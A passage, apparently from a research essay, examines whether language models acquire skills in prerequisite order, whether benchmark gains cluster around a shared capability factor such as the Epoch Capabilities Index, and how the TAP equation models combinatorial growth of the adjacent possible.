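The pace of discovery differs, however. In the urn, a larger stock always makes a novelty more likely. Under Minniti and colleagues' rule, the wait for the next skill depends on the highest priority on the frontier, so adding a thousand skills that the data hardly ever require would barely shorten it.

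Demand is usually lower for skills further down a tree, because specialised skills are needed less often than general ones. If every skill has two children and demand falls by a factor of 2.3 at each level, the frequencies follow a power law with s = 0.2. The quantization model starts from the same kind of law without trees, so both give the same curves for the loss and for the number of skills. As Minniti and colleagues point out, such a curve cannot establish that skills depend on one another. In their experiments, the fitted exponents were within 6% of the predictions when they varied the size of the network. When they varied the amount of data, the errors were between 10% and 27%, depending on which part of the curve they used.

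Chance also plays a smaller part in these theories than in the urn, where early luck has lasting effects. In the quantization model and in Minniti and colleagues' theory, the data and the network largely determine the order in which skills are learned, and any run that lasts long enough ends up with the same skills. Real networks are less orderly. Across five runs on 64 unrelated tasks, the rank correlation between a task's frequency and the time a network took to learn it ranged from −0.63 to −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the tasks strictly from most to least frequent. By the end of each run, the network had learned at least 62 of the tasks, so the totals could differ very little. Testing Taylor's law would require counts from much earlier in training, preferably from tasks that depend on one another.

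The urn also gains new colours, whereas in these theories the training data contain every skill from the beginning, and learning one only makes others easier to learn. For the set of skills to grow, the data would have to change in response to what the network had learned, but all of these theories assume that the mixture of data stays the same throughout training.

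## Do language models learn skills in prerequisite order?

Unlike the theorists' parity tasks, ordinary text doesn't specify which skills build on others. Researchers can still give a language model small tests, some of which combine the steps of others, and see which it passes first.

### Simple tasks and their combinations

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, did this with 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", putting a word in capitals or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the answer backwards.

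The study tested checkpoints of ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got 80% of the answers right. The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Over all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. It was 0.87 even for Amber and Crystal, two models trained on very different mixtures of natural language and code. Copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to came first, followed by changing a word's case, producing forms such as plurals, translation, and finally many harder tasks.

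In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task arrived no earlier than the tasks it combined. In 19 cases it arrived before one of them, and in three it arrived before both. Those three all involved picking out a first letter. The wording of the tests may explain these three cases, because the published example of the simple task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use a single word.

"No earlier" is a lenient standard. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, and a composite that appeared at the same checkpoint as its parts counted as in order. A composite that the model never learned counted too, because Liu, Sun and colleagues ranked all unlearned tasks last. Ranking them last also raises the correlation between models, since tasks too hard for all of them come last in every ranking.

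The agreement depends on using a fixed pass mark, too. The researchers compared several definitions on 36 pairs of models.

| A task counts as learned when the model reaches | Average rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80% correct, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of its own best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of its own best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

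Liu, Sun and colleagues suspect that the relative marks are misleading. A model that never gets more than 10% of answers right reaches half its best score at 5%, when it still can't do the task. That is a reasonable defence of fixed marks, but fixed marks can put composites last because a model must get every step right. If "RUNNING" takes two equally hard steps, a model needs about 89% on each to score 80% on the composite. Models may also learn a composite late because text rarely requires it. Learning a composite late is therefore weak evidence that learning the parts helped the model learn to combine them.

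Combining steps may also be partly a separate skill. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it answered correctly, and predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions were good, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. Using only the simple tasks increased the average error by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy, so the other composites evidently added information about a composite's progress beyond what the simple tasks provided.

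### The same order from different random seeds

Models from different developers differ in many ways at once, so training the same model with different seeds shows more directly how much chance affects the order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that small GPT-2 models with four different sets of starting values learned the same grammatical phenomena in the same order.

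Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models and gave them 96 tests of grammar and meaning. On the 64 tests where the models ended up above chance, the order of learning had an average correlation of 0.74 between models. Three of the tests corresponded to stages in children's speech. They covered subject-verb agreement in simple sentences, in questions and across relative clauses. Of the 48 models, 46 learned these three skills in the same order as children.

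But the models learned the skills in parallel at different speeds, which is hard to reconcile with strict prerequisites. On 95% of the tests, accuracy was already rising within the first 300 training steps. On the relative clauses, the models also seemed to rely on a shortcut, matching the verb to a nearby noun that was not its subject. Evanson and colleagues say the order could reflect how often each construction occurs, how complex it is, or both.

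Simple statistics of text account for much of what models learn. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with three architectures and two training datasets. A word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in how models predicted individual words. As training went on, every model's predictions came to reflect the frequencies of longer and longer word sequences. Models trained on similar English text could therefore learn skills in the same order even if no skill unlocks another.

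Chance still affects the details of what a model learns. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) produced the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues later studied. The main phases of learning came at similar times in nearly all 50 runs. Only two runs had unusual accuracy, and both had gone through sudden spikes in loss. But models with different seeds often gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question, so two runs can reach the same score at the same time and get different questions right. Agreement between seeds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5.

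### Forecasting induction from its precursor

Induction, which means continuing a pattern that has already appeared, is one of the few abilities whose internal parts researchers know. If a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later says "Ada", a model can predict "Quill" by finding the earlier "Ada" and copying what came after it. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines by this copying behaviour.

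An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. This previous-token head copies information from each token to the next position, so the position of "Quill" records that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, the induction head uses that record to locate "Quill" and raise its probability.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how this mechanism forms by fixing or switching off parts of a small network throughout training. The sudden improvement came from three parts that each developed smoothly, including one that copies the matched item to the output. No single induction head was essential. The network still learned the task with any one of its eight second-layer heads left on and the rest switched off, but it learned more slowly.

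*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used the previous-token head to predict when induction would appear. The study trained 30 small transformers (the usual design for language models) on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order in which the runs developed a previous-token head of a fixed strength closely matched the order in which they developed induction, with a correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

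This close match does not establish that the head causes induction, because the overall training loss ranked the runs equally well, also at 0.977. The loss did so only 50 steps in advance, however. Some runs may simply have learned everything faster.

When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, the gap between the head and induction more than doubled. The relative timing was much steadier across 80 runs with various settings, with the warning signal typically coming 84% of the way to induction, and always between 74% and 90%. This fits the explanation above, because a common pace that stretches or shrinks the whole run would produce the same pattern.

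Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, to check for false alarms. Some had only one layer, which left no later layer for the induction head. Others had two layers but were trained on a language without repetition, so copying did not help. The previous-token signal raised no false alarms in either group.

Howe then designed a language in which the previous token was useful even without induction. In ten runs where induction could not form, the previous-token head formed anyway, so the simple signal gave ten false alarms. A combined signal, which also required the model to do slightly better on repeated text, gave no false alarms. In ten runs where induction did form, the combined signal perfectly ranked the runs by when induction formed, and it came a median of 1,900 steps before induction.

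The forecasts also held on new runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the predicted intervals contained the point at which induction appeared in 10 of 10 runs of a wider network and 9 of 10 runs with a new language. Larger public models show the same order. An OLMo-2 checkpoint at one billion tokens had the precursor but could not yet copy. These results cover a single ability whose precursor was known beforehand, and Howe points out that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

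### Withholding and adding training data

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a link between two skills by whether learning the first saves training on the second. Skill A leads to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of A and B examples learns B with no more data in total than it would need from B examples alone.

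One of their tests used chains of statements such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y". The third skill was working out the value of the third variable. A model trained on an equal mixture of the first three skills mastered the third in 35.9% fewer steps than a model trained only on the third. Two thirds of the mixture covered the easier skills, so the model trained on it needed only about a fifth as many examples of the third skill.

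One skill can help a model learn another without being logically necessary for it. When two numbers are added, the tens digit may depend on a carry from the ones digit, but the ones digit never depends on the tens. Yet a model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it practised both. A map of prerequisites drawn from such links is also specific to the dataset and to how researchers divide it into skills. Chen and colleagues found 97% of the possible links when they treated types of instruction in one collection as skills, but 4% for sources of legal text and 43% for task categories in a third collection.

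Other researchers have suppressed a supposed prerequisite. Induction heads form at about the time models start to learn tasks from examples in a prompt, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that they play a major role in this wider ability. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model but excluded from its loss the 32% of tokens that it could have predicted by induction. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads.

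The model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as replying "Cairo" to "Egypt" after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. On 34 such tasks, it scored 19.5% on average, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. The ability also appeared at about the same time in both models. It therefore doesn't require strong copying, although the two had seemed to arrive together. Some weak copying survived, so the experiment can't rule out that a little is needed.

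Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for a skill to see how much of it a model would learn from everything else. In chess, the skill was responding to check. Models trained only on games without checks still learned much of it. When shown a game's first check and limited to legal replies, they ranked the player's actual move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. But they were much worse at telling legal replies from illegal ones.

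In other chess models, the moves played in check stayed in the text, but the models got no feedback on them. When Marosi and Antal restored the feedback late in training, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3–7.5% counting the steps required to restart training. To test whether the models had simply become better at learning anything, they also tried a scrambled version of the rule. A new model learned it as easily as the real rule. The experienced models, however, needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for it, so their earlier training had prepared them for the real rule in particular.

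To find out what had prepared the model to respond to check, the researchers removed feedback on positions where the king was not in check but a careless move would expose it. This cut the help the model got from the rest of its training by 63%. Removing random groups of positions cut it by only 33% or 19%, roughly in line with the share of positions removed. Learning about related positions therefore helps a model respond to check. But more than a third of the help remained, which suggests that the skill has many partial sources and no single prerequisite.

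Larger models also recover withheld skills with little training. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training text of a seven-billion-parameter model. The model then predicted Rust-specific terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. After they restored the documents, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

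Adding data for one skill can speed up the learning of later skills even when the first is not a component of them. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before about 100 billion tokens of text. They tested it on 17 tasks from the set designed by Liu, Sun and colleagues. The model reached an average score of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model trained without the logic, and finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model.

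Other symbolic exercises helped less. Models that started with nested brackets finished at 80.3%, and those that started with procedures such as sorting finished at 76.8%. The logic model was only about 1% better than the ordinary one at predicting text overall, so general progress doesn't readily explain its lead. But the comparison somewhat favours the extra training, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with extra training had reached 80%. Forming a plural doesn't require formal logic, so the logic training probably served as broad preparation rather than a prerequisite.

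### Stable order and the urn's early luck

The plain urn with triggering predicts much less agreement between runs. It holds one ball of each undrawn colour, so each is equally likely to be the next novelty. If an urn starts with three colours, all six possible orders are equally likely, and about eight of 48 runs should follow any particular order. Evanson and colleagues trained 48 models, and 46 of them learned their three skills in the same order. Early draws also determine which new colours are added to the urn, so separate runs should diverge.

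The urn would be more orderly if each novelty always brought in the same new ones. If A always brings in P and B always brings in R, then A must come before P and B before R, but P and R are still equally likely to come first. Language models learn in a more regular order than that. They tend to learn to change a word's case before they learn to translate a word, although neither task is part of the other.

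A stable order therefore favours a fixed structure over an urn. Prerequisites can be part of that structure, but on their own they would also leave P and R in random order. Unrelated skills will follow a regular order only if some are more common in the data or easier to learn than others. The theory of Minniti and colleagues combines prerequisites, frequency and ease of learning. Independent skills with fixed frequencies would also produce a stable order, so only the experiments that change the data can provide evidence that skills help one another.

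Chance probably has less effect in training than in the urn model because each training step averages over many sentences. The Pythia models use about two million tokens per step, so a single unusual sentence has little influence on what the model learns next.

Chance early in training affects how a network ends up doing its tasks. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably send otherwise identical runs towards different parameters, while later disturbances have much less effect. Early draws from an urn have a similar lasting influence. But networks with different parameters can learn the same skills in the same order.

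Luck also seems to matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of runs with different seeds first converge, then diverge, then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smaller ones never do. Likewise, the split that Zhao and colleagues found among half-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 disappeared when they used the same data with 1.5-billion-parameter versions, which consistently scored around the level of guessing or above. An urn may therefore be a better description of small models near the limit of what they can learn than of large ones.

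The evidence for a stable order is weakest for the start of training, when chance would most affect an urn model. According to van der Wal and colleagues, earlier research found that induction heads and several other mechanisms form in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens. The comparison by Liu, Sun and colleagues used checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, so it could not show the order in which these mechanisms appeared.

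The order may also depend more on how often each skill appears in the training text than on the skills themselves. Minniti and colleagues reversed the order in which models learned their parity tasks by changing only how often each task appeared. Copying may be far more common than translation even across different mixtures of text and code. Researchers could test this explanation by making translation common and copying rare in the training text, then checking whether models still learn copying first.

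## Do gains on different benchmarks arrive together?

Developers rarely publish checkpoints of their strongest models, so researchers studying those models have to use the benchmark scores of finished ones. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on them. The medians for pairs covering the same kind of task and pairs covering different kinds were only about 0.1 apart. Some of this correlation comes from the passage of time. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so if two benchmarks have scores spanning many years, those scores will be correlated whatever the benchmarks measure.

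### Few factors behind many scores

When scores on different tests rise together, statisticians look for hidden factors, each of which influences many scores at once. A good set has far fewer factors than there are tests but still accounts for most of the differences between models. Researchers disagree about how many factors describe language models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one in the same year. Maimon and colleagues (2025) found eight core skills. The number probably depends on which tests and models are analysed.

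Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used hidden factors to predict performance without training new models, an approach known as observational scaling laws. According to the summary in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a few factors explained much of the variation in scores. Within some model families, these factors rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

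Ho and colleagues themselves used a single factor. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81.

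The equation has no term for dates, compute or scores on other benchmarks. Even so, the capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better training methods would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5, even if developers had never increased training compute. Compute is therefore probably only one cause of the shared factor.

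### Two tests and one rising index

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of C called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. For each benchmark, Epoch AI also fits a curve that converts a model's index into an expected score on that benchmark.

Suppose a mathematics test has a difficulty of 140 and a programming test has a difficulty of 145. The best model has an index of 135, and the index rises by 14 points a year. The best score passes 50% on the mathematics test after about four months and on the programming test about four months later. Nothing in the example links the two skills, but an observer might conclude that learning mathematics had opened the way to programming.

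If the index rose by only six points a year, the crossings would be ten months apart. So when a shared factor speeds up, it brings unrelated crossings closer together, as a burst of triggering would.

Raising the pass mark for both tests can reverse the order in which they are passed. Suppose α is 0.1 for the mathematics test and 0.3 for the programming test. At 14 points a year, the programming score reaches 80% after about 12 months and the mathematics score after 16.

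Forecasters use the same reasoning. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a method that first predicts a general measure of ability from a model's release date or training compute, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The method requires no information about which skills build on which.

### The arrival of reasoning models

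The best candidate for a joint jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. (It has nothing to do with reinforcement in the urn.)

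According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have since gained 14 index points a year, compared with six for the best models without this training. Reasoning models also started higher. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and its line for other models was at about 132.6, a difference of roughly nine months of progress at the older rate.

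The size of the step varied widely between developers. The table compares models from Epoch AI's data with reasoning models that the same developer released at about the same time or soon after.

| Model without long reasoning | Index | Reasoning model | Index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | o1 | 142.7 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 7.5 |
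| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | 1.0 |

Many of these scores are uncertain by several points, so the smallest difference could be zero. The pairs may also differ in more than their reasoning training.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of its four measures: the index itself, a combined score on several mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and a model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On these three measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning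 tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Bengio and colleagues likewise report particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science when models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps.

Better text prediction doesn't explain the jump. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on pretraining loss, a model's loss before any reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's version of the capability index uses Epoch AI's method and adds internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on this index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, less than o1. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet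 also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

### One cause or a chain?

Reinforcement learning could have raised many scores directly, as a common cause. Or it could have given models one new skill, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes, which then made many other tasks possible. The second explanation resembles a novelty in the urn that adds many new colours.

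Release dates can't show whether one gain led to another during training, because all of a model's gains become public on the same day. To see the order in which the gains appeared, researchers would need to score checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage on many benchmarks. They could also train one copy of a model on mathematics alone and another on programming alone, then measure how much training in each skill improved the other.

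The uneven pattern of gains slightly favours separate improvements with a common cause. Developers have deliberately worked on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because software can check most answers. If a general reasoning skill had produced all the gains, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated too, but no acceleration was detected. Epoch AI points out, however, that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and that its record before reasoning models covers only about a year. The benchmark could therefore have missed a real acceleration.

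The common cause itself combined several changes. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning and using more compute for each answer. Epoch AI does not try to say how much each change contributed.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores roughly agree. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. If a shared influence on the whole industry, such as the supply of chips, had caused the acceleration, both companies should have sped up at about the same time. The delay fits better with a training method that each company mastered at its own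 pace. However, Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already brought a step up in scores in February 2025, months before the faster pace began.

nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later acceleration may be the same change in reinforcement learning, arriving late. Others attribute it to coding agents that help with AI research, a possibility that involves AI progress feeding back on itself.

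### Smooth, stepped or accelerating?

Two straight lines with a step between them describe the index well up to August 2026. However, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve in its April 2026 report by how well each predicted later data, and several that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well as the two lines. The record is too short to show whether progress has changed pace once or is continually speeding up.

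Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line that could change slope but could not jump. Their best fit changes slope in April 2024, when growth rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is five months before the first reasoning models, but those models could still be the cause, because a line that cannot jump may have to steepen early to reach the higher scores that follow a jump. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The acceleration in the real data, a factor of 1.95, fell just short of their threshold of 2.

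METR's time horizons also suggest that progress has accelerated. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the time horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and may have doubled every four months since, which is 75% faster. Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 40% and dates it to October 2024. This evidence isn't independent, though, because the single capability number accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons, and both measures draw heavily on programming tasks.

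Whether growth counts as accelerating also depends on the scale. A steady rise of 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every four or five months, and neither scale is the natural one. Smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't remove a jump or a sharp bend, so jumps and sharp bends are better evidence of a change than curvature is.

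The evidence for 2026 is less clear. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study by METR researchers, examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so the change may be smaller for other text. Epoch AI's index shows no comparable acceleration. Its highest score rose from 156.2 in February 2026 to 162.5 in June, only slightly faster than the trend, and no model in the data had beaten that score by mid-August.

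Later models may change this. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. In 2024, the index jumped while loss stayed the same. If the two are now moving together, the main cause of the shared factor has changed. Larger training runs are probably not the only cause, since the report quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

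Progress looks far more abrupt on single benchmarks. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge across many fields, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2%, with tools, in November 2026. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so scores can climb this fast even when the underlying index rises at a constant rate.

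### Tests built just out of reach

Benchmark makers influence when crossings happen. A test is useless for comparing models if they all pass it or all score zero. Makers therefore design tests that are slightly too hard for the best current models, and researchers lose interest in a test once models get nearly perfect scores.

This alone can produce clusters. Suppose several groups release ten tests in the same month, with difficulties spread evenly from 4 to 14 points above the best model's index. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the best model will pass 50% on all ten over a span of about nine months, whatever the tests measure. Something like this may have happened in 2025. Nearly a third of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in the first half of that year, shortly after the first reasoning models. Part of any later cluster of crossings would be due to so many tests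 coming out close together.

Developers also tend to publish the scores that make their models look good. Epoch AI tries to counter this by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. When models improve, they will then seem to succeed on these tests earlier than expected. The collection also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a jump in those subjects looks more general than it is.

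Lists of AI abilities can omit whole categories. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, all of which had become prominent by 2025. Erdil uses this to criticise forecasters who expect AI to spread gradually into tasks that resemble those it can already do. The criticism is a reason not to judge what is adjacent from a list of benchmarks, but it doesn't refute the adjacent possible, because tasks that look alike to people may not be one step apart for a model.

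By late 2026, the most advanced capabilities were also difficult to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those most relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

### Taking out the shared factor

The decisive test is whether crossings still cluster once the shared factor is removed. For each benchmark, a researcher would use the index to predict when each developer's models should pass a fixed mark, then record how early or late they passed it. Developers who reach A earlier than their index predicts should also tend to reach B early if A helps bring about B, but not if a common cause explains everything.

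The researcher would have to calculate the index without A or B, since otherwise those scores would help determine the prediction. The test would also have to account for release dates, because a single model release can produce several crossings on the same day.

Epoch AI and Ho et al. both examined what remains in the scores, but neither ran this test on crossing dates. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single factor captured about half the variation in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. A second factor was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

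The second factor linked several tests of agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. Models that did better than expected on one of these tests tended to do better on the others, and worse on tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this factor were all versions of Claude, and Anthropic has concentrated on agents that write software. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images. Agent skills that help with one another could explain both results, but a developer's priorities explain them at least as well.

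Epoch AI sets out two explanations for the dominant first factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, and suggests testing models on something unusual that their training data could not have covered.

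The absence of other clear factors is weak evidence against links between skills, because many models had no score on some of the benchmarks. Epoch AI filled these gaps using the five most similar models, which may make models look more alike than they are and could hide small links.

Removing the shared factor can also remove evidence that one capability unlocked others. If learning to reason unlocked dozens of other skills, scores on all of them would rise together, and the whole rise would count as general capability. The test can therefore detect a link between two particular skills, such as using a web browser and operating a spreadsheet, but it would miss a single novelty that unlocked nearly every skill.

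## Do new AI abilities enlarge the set of what can be reached next?

The adjacent-possible claim is that abilities are linked and that the set of possibilities grows. For AI, that growth could mean several things, and only some of them go beyond a fixed list of skills.

### What could be growing

More abilities can come within reach even if the set of possible ones stays the same. In Erdil's view of AI, the possible tasks are those a human brain can do, and each has an intrinsic difficulty that doesn't depend on which tasks AI models have already mastered. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and about 10²⁴ in total by the age of 30. By 2025, developers could match both figures and, for most tasks, had as much data as a person learns from, but they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

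The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The 53 simple tasks that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested would form 1,378 pairs, although many would be pointless and the researchers used only 38 composites. But anyone who knows the basic skills could list every combination in advance.

The output of AI models can also change the world in which developers build the next ones. Theories of skill learning assume a fixed mixture of training data, and this assumption is therefore reasonable within one training run but not from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Developers train language models partly on public code, so later models will learn partly from the work of earlier ones.

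This kind of growth can create tasks that nobody could have listed beforehand. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes employees who build tools to track AI agents and who monitor chains of agents. These tasks did not exist ten years earlier because there were no such agents.

### The TAP equation

Kauffman and others have expressed the multiplying of combinations in an equation known as TAP, short for the theory of the adjacent possible. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, start from this version:

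Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i), summed from i = 1 to Mₜ

Mₜ is the number of items that exist at step t, and C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The weight αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yield something new at each step, and it shrinks as i grows because larger combinations are harder to find and test. The number of items at the next step is therefore Mₜ plus a weighted count of the possible combinations.

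If αᵢ is α to the power i, the sum simplifies to (1 + α)ᴹ − 1. Steel and colleagues work through an example that starts with 10 items and sets α to 0.01. New items arrive at random, at an average rate equal to this sum. Their formula gives the following averages.

| Items in stock | New items per step | Average step at which the stock reaches this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 67 |
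| 50 | 0.64 | 147 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 195 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 227 |
| 500 | 144 | 241 |

The first doubling takes 67 steps, and going from 100 to 200 items takes 32. The stock becomes infinite at about step 242, less than one step after it reaches 500 items. No real stock can become infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point before then.

Combinations contribute little to growth on the long plateau. They account for about 4% of growth when there are 10 items and 41% when there are 100. The rest comes from single items that each lead to a new one, which alone would produce steady growth of 1% a step. Someone who had seen only the first hundred steps could easily mistake the process for ordinary exponential growth.

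The timing of the explosion also depends strongly on α. Doubling α to 0.02 moves it from step 242 to step 89, and halving α to 0.005 delays it until step 616. A forecaster working during the plateau would have to estimate α from only a few new items.

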